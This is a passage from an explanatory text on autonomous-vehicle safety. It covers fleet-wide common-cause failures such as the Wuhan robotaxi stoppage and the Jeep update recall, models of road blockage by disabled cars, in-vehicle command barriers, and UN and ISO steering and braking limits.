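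In its school-bus recall, Waymo argued that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Sensors reduce the danger, but they cannot shorten the braking distance. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 7.1 metres to stop, so it would hit a child who stepped out from behind the bus 5 metres in front of it. A car that had stayed stopped for the bus would not need to brake for the child.

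Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. A fleet can have such a record and still pass school buses illegally, because most such violations cause no crash. Estimating the risk per violation would require a count of all violations, including unreported ones.

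## How one failure can cause many accidents

A wrong command to one car can cause a pile-up if the cars behind are too close to stop. A fault in a computer shared by many cars can also lead to many accidents, because it can stop hundreds of cars on different streets at the same moment.

### Chain collisions and fleet failures

One car that brakes unexpectedly can cause a chain collision among the cars behind it. Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 25 metres per second with gaps of 25 metres, and the driving system of the leading car brakes at 5 metres per second squared for no reason. Each driver behind starts braking 1.3 seconds after the car in front, an average reaction time. A car travels 32.5 metres in that time, but the gap is only 25 metres, so each driver has 7.5 metres less braking distance than the driver ahead.

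| Position in the line | Braking distance available | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2 | 55.0 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| 3 | 47.5 m | 6.6 m/s² |
| 4 | 40.0 m | 7.8 m/s² |
| 5 | 32.5 m | 9.6 m/s² |

Drivers brake at about 5.4 metres per second squared on average for an unexpected obstacle, so even the second car may hit the first. The fifth driver reacts as fast as the others but must brake about as hard as good tyres allow on a dry road. With gaps of 50 metres, each driver would have 17.5 metres more to brake in than the driver ahead, and could brake more gently. Following distance therefore limits how far a chain collision can spread.

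A fleet failure can affect cars that are kilometres apart, because the fault reaches them through their software or their radio link. Each affected car can then start its own chain collision.

### What the cars in a fleet share

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several components or vehicles that people had assumed were independent. If two computers in a car each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If the computers also share a software fault that stops both once in a million hours, a double failure becomes about 100 times as likely, and the shared fault causes nearly all double failures.

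The same reasoning applies to a fleet, whose cars can share several things:

| Shared element | Cars affected by a fault | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Those that meet the conditions that expose the fault | Whenever each car meets them |
| Server or mobile network | Those that need the connection | All at once |
| Map | Those that pass the wrong entry | One after another |
| Over-the-air update | Those that have installed it | After each installation |

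Cars that share a software fault fail at the same time only if something triggers it in many of them at once. Waymo's cars passed school buses illegally one at a time, because each car had to encounter a bus first.

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars, and the cars blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. The power cut came from outside the company, so even a perfectly reliable server would not have prevented it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing that emergency crews had to move the cars themselves and were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo later changed its software.

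### Two fleets with the same average

Two operators each have 1,000 cars. In one fleet, each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping each hour, independently of the others. In the other, the cars stop only when a server they all depend on fails, which has the same hourly probability and stops every car at once.

| | Independent faults | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that stop per hour | 0.1 | 0.1 |
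| Chance that at least one car stops in a given hour | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance that at least two cars stop in a given hour | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance that all 1,000 stop in a given hour | Practically zero | 0.01% |

The operator with independent faults deals with a stopped car about every ten hours. The operator with the shared server has no stopped cars for an average of 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months, and then has 1,000 at once. Ten recovery crews that can each clear one car an hour would keep up with the independent faults, but they would need 100 hours to clear the cars stopped by a server failure.

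Over the long run, these fleets have the same rate of stops per car and per kilometre, so a safety record based on either rate won't show which is more dangerous. In the short run, the fleet with the shared server can look safer even though it is more dangerous, because it has a 42% chance of going a whole year without a stop.

Real fleets have both kinds of fault. Suppose the cars in the independent fleet also use a server that fails once in a million hours. The server adds 1% to the average number of stopped cars, and a single operator would expect one outage in 114 years. Among 100 such operators, though, an outage would stop one operator's whole fleet about every 14 months.

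### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, Reuters (2026) reported. Baidu had hundreds of cars in the city, according to Taipei Times (2026), so that figure does not show that the whole fleet failed.

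Police said that passengers had left the cars safely and that nobody was hurt, according to Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure*. But there were collisions. Carscoops describes dashcam footage of a driver crashing into the back of a stopped robotaxi, and Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of several cars hit from behind. The videos don't contradict the police statement, since collisions don't always cause injuries. None of these accounts includes an official count of the collisions.

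Some passengers stayed in their cars because the cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One of them, Lu Guanggu, told Wang's news outlet that a 20-minute journey had taken nearly two hours. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up, and that the passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before getting through. A support centre that can handle one stopped car at a time can fail its passengers when 100 cars stop together.

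The cause of the stoppage is uncertain. The police's preliminary finding was "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, the servers or the connection between them. Wuhan's transport bureau said in April that it would publish the results of its investigation. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication with the servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact, without citing an official finding, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered a safety response that stopped them where they were.

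The messages inside the cars do not establish what caused the failure. A screen in one car reported a driving system malfunction, while an automated voice in Lu's car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu also said that his car pulled off the main carriageway after the emergency system responded. The car could evidently still drive, which fits Zhu's explanation, but a passenger could not tell whether the connection had been restored or the car's own software had restarted.

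If the communication theory is right, each car may have done what its designers intended. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car that has lost contact on a quiet street, but when 100 cars stop together, some of them on fast ring roads, they become obstacles. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017) foresaw a version of this problem in *Collective behavior and emergent risks*. Other researchers had proposed that a car should stop when it detects an intrusion, and Vivek and colleagues pointed out that the proposal considered only a single car. If an attack reached many cars with this defence, they would all stop.

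Chinese regulators responded by halting new permits for driverless cars, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. In late November it was road-testing in one district to prepare for a gradual return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

### An update that cut the drive power

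Cars with human drivers can suffer a common-cause failure too. On 10 October 2025, some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an over-the-air update for its entertainment system. WardsAuto reports that cars then suddenly lost power and stranded their drivers.

The update affected software in the unit that handles the car's radio link. It could disrupt that unit's communication with the hybrid control processor, which manages the engine and the electric motor. The processor might then restart while the car was moving, which could cut the drive power without warning, according to the manufacturer's recall report to NHTSA. An entertainment update could therefore stop the car even though it contained no command to the motor.

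The manufacturer, FCA US, opened an investigation on 14 October and filed the recall three days later. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles from the 2023 to 2025 model years, and NHTSA (2025) attributes the fault to a software error in the update. These documents confirm the defect and the crash risk, but the recall total is not the number of cars that stalled on the road.

The same company separately recalled some Jeep Grand Cherokee hybrids, which could also lose drive power because the hybrid processor misread a signal when the battery's control unit restarted. The faulty software had entered production in July 2021, more than four years before the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V576* (2025). The recall covered 91,787 vehicles, and the company believed about 1% of them had the defect, as FOX 26 Houston's *Stellantis to recall more than 91,000 Jeep Grand Cherokee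 vehicles* reported.

The Grand Cherokee recall covered more vehicles, but the Wrangler fault appeared far more abruptly. A factory fault enters the fleet as the plant builds each car, and warning signs can emerge over months or years. An update can put a new fault into thousands of finished cars within days. Releasing the update in stages would leave fewer cars exposed when the first complaints arrive.

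### How many stopped cars block a road

On a road with several lanes, traffic can pass stopped cars until they line up across every lane. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how likely such a blockage is after an attack that disables many cars at once. The calculation does not depend on how the cars are disabled, so it applies equally to a server fault or a bad update.

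Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes form a barrier if they are too close together for a third car to weave between them. In dense traffic a car takes up about 7 metres, including the space around it. The moving car needs 7 metres for itself, and half of each stopped car takes up another 3.5, so the centres of the stopped cars must be at least 14 metres apart. Let *s* be this distance and *L* the length of the road. If each car is equally likely to be anywhere along the road, the chance that a given pair forms a barrier is

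*q* = (*s*/*L*) × (2 − *s*/*L*)

On a road of 1,000 metres, *q* is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8%. With *k* lanes and *n* disabled cars in each lane, the chance of a full blockage is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*k*−1))^(*n*^*k*)

On a two-lane road with six disabled cars in each lane, 6 × 6 = 36 pairs could form a barrier, each with a 2.8% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is 0.972³⁶, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a full blockage. Vivek and colleagues round this to about 60%. A third lane makes a blockage less likely because three cars have to line up. Although there are 216 possible groups of three, each has only a 0.077% chance of blocking the road, so the overall chance falls to 15%.

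| Disabled cars per km per lane | Two lanes blocked | Three lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 12 | 98% | 74% |

The risk of a blockage rises much faster than the number of cars. On the three-lane road, doubling the cars from six to twelve per lane makes a blockage almost five times as likely. A fallback can help even if it does not always work. If half the cars in the two-lane example left the road before stopping, the chance of a blockage would drop from 64% to 22%.

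These numbers come from a simplified calculation, which assumes that every lane has the same number of disabled cars, that they stop where they are, and that nobody removes them. The formula also treats each group of cars as independent of the others, even though one car belongs to many groups. The two-lane figure depends on the 14-metre distance as well, and would be just over half if drivers could squeeze through when the centres were only 10 metres apart.

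Vivek and colleagues checked the formula against simulated traffic in which drivers changed lanes to get round the stopped cars. They also applied it to recorded positions of real cars on US roads, treating a random selection of them as disabled. The formula closely predicted the results in both tests, accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The recordings support the assumption about where cars are on the road, but they contain no mass stoppage, so they cannot show how real drivers would respond to one.

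In simulations of a three-lane road, traffic stopped completely about 85% of the time. That figure is not a forecast for a typical attack, because it covers a very wide range of conditions, including runs in which every car was disabled. In the other 15%, traffic kept moving, but at a much lower rate of about 400 vehicles per hour in each lane.

Disabled cars standing across every lane close a road at once, however little other traffic there is. An ordinary traffic jam builds up gradually as cars queue behind an obstacle, and diverting traffic can relieve it. Reopening a fully blocked road requires moving at least one of the disabled cars.

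### Manhattan and access for ambulances

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They randomly marked each street as open or blocked, using the formula's probability for its length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions a vehicle could still travel between. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, the network broke into separate pieces, none of which connected most of the island.

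At that density, the formula gives a two-lane road a 99% chance of blockage if it is a kilometre long, but only 40% if it is 100 metres long. Most city streets are far shorter than a kilometre, which helps explain why Manhattan's street network stays connected for so long. Drivers can also go round a blocked street until too many of the alternatives have closed.

Below about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, vehicles from almost anywhere could still reach a hospital or a fire station. Access fell sharply once the road network had broken up. Above about 30, those services could be reached only from the junctions where they were located. Although hospitals are well spread across the island, an ambulance might be a few streets from a patient and have no open route.

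Thirteen cars per kilometre per lane is about 10% of the number that would fill Manhattan's streets bumper to bumper, or about 30% of the vehicles present in moderate traffic. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling all the cars from one of these makers during the rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the network. For two makers, the chance was more than 95%. These estimates are a worst case because they assume that every car of a make is connected and has the same weakness, while in practice makers sell many models with different electronics.

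Local damage can begin far below the threshold. With 2,500 disabled cars, Manhattan's road network as a whole stayed connected, but in one random run the cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

The study also found that if the city's connected cars were split among 20 separate networks, each with 5% of the cars, an attack on any one network would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street grid. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, the failure of one of 20 separate servers would stop 50 cars instead of 1,000. The average would remain 0.1 cars stopped per hour, because there would be 20 times as many servers to fail. Splitting the fleet helps only if the servers are really separate, because one faulty update installed on all 20 could still stop every car.

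### What the blockage model leaves out

The model counts routes and does not estimate casualties. It starts with cars that have already stopped, so it does not cover what happens before then, including whether another vehicle hits them.

A driver sees a stopped car 60 metres ahead, reacts after 1.3 seconds and brakes at 5.4 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, the driver stops with more than 20 metres to spare. From 90 km/h, the driver needs about 90 metres to stop, so hits the car at roughly 65 km/h. The blockage formula gives the stopped car the same weight in both cases.

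The number of stopped cars matters even when they are too far apart to block a road. If each stopped car had a hypothetical 3% chance of being hit, a single breakdown would usually end without a collision. With 100 stopped cars, the chance of at least one collision would be 95%.

Stopped cars can cause collisions even when there are too few to block much of the road, as Wuhan illustrates. If the 100 cars there had stopped along 50 kilometres of two-lane carriageway, there would have been one car per kilometre per lane. At that density, which is far below Manhattan's threshold, the formula gives about a 3% chance that any given kilometre would be fully blocked. The failure still caused collisions and left people sitting in the middle of fast traffic. In San Francisco, at most 1,000 cars were enough to obstruct emergency vehicles.

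The model also does not cover cars that keep moving. A fault that made many cars accelerate or steer wrongly could cause collisions within seconds, before any blockage formed. Estimating the injuries would require the number of cars affected, the chance that each one hits something and the likely severity of each impact, all of which depend on speed and surrounding traffic. The collisions would also lead to more ambulance calls just as roads were closing, and Vivek and colleagues did not simulate this combination.

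Vivek and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was "no precedent" for hacking vehicles on such a scale, so they could not compare their predictions with a real attack. The later mass failures in San Francisco, Wuhan and the Jeep fleet do not provide one. A power cut started the San Francisco failure, and a software error started the Jeep failure. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage has not been published, but police described it as a system failure, not as an attack. The Subaru flaw affected a whole fleet, but it gave access only to remote services such as unlocking and starting.

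## Limits on commands inside the vehicle

Carmakers can put several barriers between a driving computer and the actuators. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second when its steering unit receives a request for a sharp turn. Whether the car turns depends on who sent the request and which of these barriers the car has:

| Barrier | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks joined by a gateway | A steering request from the entertainment unit | A request from the driving computer, which the gateway has to forward |
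| Message permissions | A module sending or changing messages that its job does not involve | Wrong values in messages that its job does involve |
| Message authentication | Forged, altered or repeated messages | Wrong commands from a unit that holds the right key |
| Command limits | Extreme or sudden movements | Moderate commands in the wrong situation |
| Driver override | Wrong commands that the driver notices in time | Commands that act faster than the driver, and all commands in a car without one |

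### Gateways between networks

In the 2011 experiments, an intruder could get from the CD player to the brakes through control units that the car's networks shared. A gateway is a control unit that connects networks but forwards only the messages on an approved list. For example, the entertainment system may need the car's speed to adjust the volume, so the gateway forwards speed readings to it. No entertainment function needs to apply the brakes, so the gateway blocks any braking request from that system.

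A gateway filters only the messages that pass between networks, so it can't block commands that a compromised unit already on the brake network sends within that network. The gateway is also a computer, and an intruder who changes its list can get commands through it.

A gateway also does not prevent every failure that spreads from one unit to another. The faulty Jeep Wrangler update could cut drive power without sending any command to the motor, so a filter that blocks forbidden motor commands would not have stopped that failure.

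### Permission to send each kind of message

A driving computer runs many programs, called modules, that locate the car, detect obstacles, plan a path and so on. Modules exchange messages, and each has permission to read some kinds and send others. Under the principle of least privilege, a basic rule of computer security, a module should have only the permissions its job requires.

In *AVGuardian*, a study for a 2020 European security conference, Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues examined how well two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, follow this rule. Each system used 60 to 80 types of message, some with dozens of fields. Permissions covered whole messages, so a module that needed one field could read every field in the message, and a module that only had to copy a value from one message to another could also change it.

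The researchers' analysis program found 581 excess permissions in Apollo. Of these, 520 were permissions to read data, which can expose information about the car's owner, and 61 were permissions to write it, which can change how the car moves. In Autoware, one module could alter the steering, accelerator and brake commands when it only needed to pass them on. In Apollo, the researchers showed that an intruder in a single module could make the car stop detecting the vehicle ahead and crash into it. Baidu's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid under the study's assumptions.

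Those assumptions gave the attacker a strong starting position, with full control of one module. But Hong and colleagues also assumed that authentication and the existing permissions worked correctly, and the attacks still succeeded. The count of 61 doesn't measure how many ways there are to crash a car, since the researchers built only three attacks and one of the possible consequences was identity theft.

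Their remedy sets permissions for each message field and enforces them in the software layer that carries the messages, where a compromised module cannot switch them off. The remedy delayed Apollo's control decisions by 8 to 10 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 20 to 25 centimetres.

Tighter permissions reduce the number of modules from which an intruder can steer the car, but they can't reduce it to zero, because the module that calculates the steering angle must have permission to send it.

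### Why an authentic command can still be harmful

To let a control unit check who sent a CAN message, a carmaker can add a tag that the sender calculates from the message, a secret key and a counter:

tag = *F*(key, message, counter)

The steering unit holds the same key, calculates the tag itself and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An intruder in another unit, without the key, would have to guess the tag, and a random guess at a 24-bit tag succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts. Changing a message changes its correct tag, so the steering unit can reject altered messages. It can also reject a recorded message that is sent again, because the counter rises with every message. The drawback is that a 24-bit tag takes up three of the eight data bytes in a classic CAN message.

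A correct tag proves that the sender had the key, but not that the command is safe. If an intruder takes over the driving computer and requests a swerve, the computer tags the request correctly, as it does all its steering commands, and the steering unit accepts it. Keeping the key in a protected chip prevents the intruder from copying it to another device, but they can still use the chip to tag new commands for as long as they control the computer.

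Authentication does not stop a wrong command caused by a misleading sign, a backdoor or a software defect, because the command comes from the genuine driving system. If several units share one key, any of them can also impersonate the others.

Authentication is still worth having because it limits an intruder to sending steering commands from units that hold the key, instead of from any unit on the right network. It also lets the steering unit apply different limits to different senders.

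### Limits outside the driving software

A command limit can restrain even an authorised sender, as long as the intruder or defect affecting the sender cannot also remove the limit. In openpilot, the interface unit that can block the main computer's commands also enforces limits on them. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, functional safety does not depend on the neural network or anything else running on the main computer. The same limits therefore apply even if the network produces nonsense.

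The interface unit sends only message types the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so the car's own control units add protection. This protection matters because a power steering motor can be stronger than the driver.

The interface unit runs software too, and users can modify it. *Safety*, a page of comma.ai's documentation, requires anyone who changes the safety code to keep the full set of safety tests, pass them all and stop using the openpilot trademark. The company bans rule-breakers from its servers, but a ban cannot physically stop someone from driving with the limits removed.

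A steering limit also has to change with speed. If *v* is the car's speed, *L* the distance between its axles and *δ* the angle of its front wheels, its sideways acceleration is roughly

*a* = *v*² tan *δ* / *L*

In a car with 2.8 metres between the axles, a sideways acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared corresponds to a wheel angle of about 16 degrees at 5 metres per second, but only 0.6 degrees at 25 metres per second. A single fixed angle limit would either prevent the car from turning into a side street or allow it to swerve violently on a motorway. The limit must therefore vary with speed, and the unit that enforces it needs a speed reading that the driving computer cannot alter.

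### How far the car moves before a driver reacts

*Safety* sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second requirement, openpilot follows international standards. According to the page, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways at maximum steering.

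If the sideways acceleration *a* is constant, setting the distance ½*at*² to 1 metre and the time *t* to 0.9 seconds gives

*a* = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared

On a straight road, with 0.9 metres between the car and the lane line, a wrong command at this limit has the following effect:

| Time after the wrong command | Sideways movement | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.45 m | Last moment at which an equal correction keeps the car in its lane |
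| 0.85 s | 0.9 m | The car reaches the lane line |
| 1.3 s | 2.1 m | A driver with an average reaction time starts to respond |
| 2.5 s | 7.8 m | A driver with the road designers' cautious reaction time starts to respond |

The limit is therefore too loose for an average driver to keep the car in its lane after the worst command it allows. It still helps, because tyres with good grip on a dry road might allow a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which would move the car almost 7 metres in 1.3 seconds instead of 2.1.

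The comparison may be too pessimistic for a driver who is holding the wheel. Most published reaction times measure how long people take to respond to something they see, but this driver can feel the wheel start to turn and resist it. A driver whose hands are off the wheel can't feel it move.

### Current limits in UN and ISO rules

Three documents set the main limits for assisted steering and cruise control. Two are voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), both titled *Intelligent transport systems*. The 2014 standard covers lane keeping assistance, and the 2018 standard covers adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The third document, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers Level 2 systems, which must comply with it to be approved in countries that apply it.

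*Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) lists the limits on cruise control's acceleration and braking, and *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) lists the limits on how quickly its braking may build up.

| Function | Movement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping (ISO) | Sideways acceleration | 3 m/s² |
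| Lane keeping (ISO) | Change in sideways acceleration | 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second |
| Cruise control (ISO) | Acceleration | 4 m/s² at low speed, falling to 2 at high speed |
| Cruise control (ISO) | Braking | 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 at high speed |
| Cruise control (ISO) | Build-up of braking | 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s, 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s |
| Level 2 in its lane (UNECE) | Sideways acceleration | 3 m/s² for cars, with exceptions |
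| Level 2 lane change (UNECE) | Sideways acceleration | 1.5 m/s² more than the bend requires, 3.5 in total |

Openpilot's figure of 0.9 seconds follows from the lane-keeping limits. They restrict how fast sideways acceleration can change to an average of 5 metres per second cubed over half a second. The acceleration can therefore jump by 2.5 metres per second squared at once, then rise to the maximum of 3 metres per second squared half a second later. A car that used the whole allowance would move 1 metre sideways in 0.88 seconds.

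A limit on total sideways acceleration allows a larger error in a bend than on a straight road. Suppose a car needs to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared to the left to follow its lane. A wrong command for 3 to the right is within the limit, but it changes the car's acceleration by 5. The limit on how fast acceleration can change spreads this over half a second or more, which gives the driver little extra time to react.

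The UN regulation allows a Level 2 car to exceed 3 metres per second squared within its lane, for example to avoid holding up traffic in a bend. When it does, the system must display a notice about the situation and keep to the speed limit, the car must remain controllable, and the driver must not be receiving an inattention warning. The regulation sets no single limit for ordinary braking, which must stay "manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic" unless safety requires harder braking.

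ISO is preparing to replace both standards. It has sent its members *Intelligent transport systems*, a draft fourth edition of the cruise-control standard, for comment, and it has a working draft for lane keeping. The 2014 and 2018 editions remain current until the new ones are final.

### What a driver can override

Under the UN regulation, a driver must be able to override the system's steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. Braking harder than the system also overrides it, and the system may not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. Pressing the accelerator for more acceleration than the system is providing overrides it too, but the system takes over again afterwards.

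The regulation also requires the car to stay controllable after a failure, taking the driver's likely reaction time into account, but it does not specify a number of seconds. Manufacturers can meet the requirement by limiting the steering, adjusting the car's position in the lane or monitoring the driver. An approval authority assesses the result.

The weak point is the driver's attention, because a low override force helps only a driver who has noticed the problem. A Level 2 system may wait until the driver has looked away for 5 seconds before it tells them to look back at the road. In that time, a car at 25 metres per second travels 125 metres, and a steering command at the permitted limit could take it out of its lane in a fraction of that time.

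Always giving priority to either the human or the software can also fail. *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Its anti-stall software had priority over the pilots and relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, the pilots struggled to regain control from the software, and two aircraft crashed. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and never lets the software alone override the pilots, so it cannot stop a pilot who makes a mistake or crashes on purpose.

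Cars already let the driver overrule cruise control and let automatic emergency braking overrule the driver. Voros, Li and colleagues (2025) tested steering software that can also overrule the driver. When a driver on a test track deliberately tried to leave the lane, the software corrected the steering just enough to prevent it, without a sudden jerk. Such a system can save an inattentive driver, but if its estimate of the lane is wrong, the driver may need to overpower it. Chen and Shin propose a checker that assesses the situation before deciding whose command the car should follow.

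### Tight limits and emergency manoeuvres

A limit that weakens wrong commands also weakens correct ones. The table shows how much road a car travelling at 25 metres per second needs to move 2 metres sideways past an obstacle, and how long a wrong command takes to move the same car 0.9 metres to the lane line.

| Limit on sideways acceleration | Wrong command reaches the lane line after | Road needed to move 2 m sideways |
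|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 50 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 0.85 s | 32 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.55 s | 20 m |

With an obstacle 25 metres ahead, only the car with the highest limit gets past. The road needed for a swerve and the time before a wrong command takes the car out of its lane are both inversely proportional to the square root of the limit. Making the limit four times as high halves the road needed, but it also halves that time, so no single value does well at both.

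Braking limits have the same drawback. A car travelling at 25 metres per second takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared if its deceleration can increase at only 2.5 metres per second cubed. If it then holds that deceleration, it stops after a total of about 106 metres, or slightly less if the limit rises as the car slows. A car that could brake at 8 metres per second squared from the start would stop in 39 metres.

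The cruise-control standard allows a time gap as short as 0.8 seconds, which is 20 metres at this speed. Drivers who meet an unexpected obstacle brake at 5.4 metres per second squared on average. If the car ahead brakes this hard, a following car that starts braking at the same instant but stays within the cruise-control limits hits it after 3.6 seconds, while moving about 9 metres per second (33 km/h) faster. With a gap of 2 seconds, the following car stops just short.

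*Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) found that openpilot and commercial cruise-control systems limit braking to less than the brakes can deliver, especially at high speed. When the car ahead slowed abruptly, the limit could leave a dangerously small gap. The researchers occasionally encountered and recorded such situations while driving on real roads.

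At Level 2, the driver and automatic emergency braking can both make up for the driving system's limited braking. The driver can brake or swerve as hard as the tyres allow, because the limits apply only to the driving system. The UN regulation also requires automatic emergency braking, which the driving system may not suppress. The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that braking below 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid. Emergency braking can therefore be harder than the driving system's braking, but it should happen only in rare situations. If the emergency system detects an obstacle that isn't there, however, the car may brake hard in front of following traffic.

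At Level 4 there is no driver to swerve or brake, so the driving system needs enough authority to do both. UN Regulation 157, as reproduced by MarkLines, requires lane keeping systems that replace the driver on certain roads to "manage all situations including failures", but it still lets a driver override them at any time. A car without a driver lacks that protection. Its steering and braking limits also have to be closer to what the tyres can do, so they offer less protection against a wrong command.

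Refusing a command is also riskier at Level 4. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* relies on the principle that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver is supposed to be ready to steer. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 25 metres per second in a bend with a radius of 500 metres. If its interface unit blocked all steering commands and the wheels returned to straight ahead, the car would reach the lane line in 1.2 seconds. A barrier that can block the driving computer therefore needs another source of safe commands.

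### Steering without a column

A driver in an ordinary car can resist the power steering motor through the column, as long as a torque limit keeps the motor from overpowering the driver. A steer-by-wire car has no column. One actuator turns the road wheels, and another creates the resistance the driver feels at the steering wheel.

A fault or an intruder that blocks the driver's steering signal prevents the driver from overriding the driving system. The resistance in the steering wheel is artificial, so if the actuator that produces it fails, the driver may not feel that the road wheels are turning.

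Command limits also become harder to set, because the actuator at the road wheels must accept both the large wheel angle a driver needs to park and the hard swerve a driver may need in an emergency. The driving system can have tighter limits only if the actuator can distinguish its commands from the driver's. Authentication then protects the driver's authority over the steering as well as keeping intruders out.

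ISO's *Road vehicles*, a set of safety guidelines for steer-by-wire, covers manual driving with the driver's hands on the wheel. It contains no requirements for automated steering, so it does not settle these questions for driving systems. ISO also describes the requirements it does include as "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

### The Cybercab

Tesla began using a small number of Cybercabs commercially in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A passenger who sees the car heading for a red light cannot brake or steer. They can at most request a stop, which a computer has to carry out.

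Removing the controls prevents a passenger from grabbing the wheel or pressing the wrong pedal, but every protection against a wrong command then has to come from the car's own components or from staff outside it. If staff attach temporary controls to move a car, the car also needs a secure way to decide when to accept commands from those controls.

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can check afterwards. It opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification on the day the service began, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. One question is how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable to this kind of car. The brake standard is an obvious difficulty. Rivers (2026) points out in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that it requires the service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control".

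On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Among other things, it asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It replied, but Rivers reported on 6 November that its public response was one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. The public therefore cannot judge Tesla's reasoning.

Tesla could have sought a federal exemption for its vehicles, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox successfully did, but it did not use that process, according to Bode (2026) in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*. Bode quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who believes the agency made clear in the Zoox case that it expects developers of driverless vehicles to apply for exemptions.

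In June, Richman (2026) reported in *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* that the US government had proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for driverless cars. NHTSA has begun work on eight rule changes, including ones on brake pedals and mirrors, but existing standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The audit concerns whether Tesla certified the car lawfully, and is not a finding that its driving system is unsafe. A rule change could make the missing pedal legal, but it would not give the passenger a way to overrule a wrong command.

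## Independent checks and fallback systems

When a driverless car rejects a suspicious command, another component has to supply a better one. Designers therefore add a checker, which evaluates the driving system's commands and can refuse or replace them, and a fallback behavior for when the driving system is unreliable. Unlike a fixed command limit, a checker can take the surrounding traffic into account, but false information about that traffic can mislead the checker as easily as it can mislead the driving system.

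### The Simplex design

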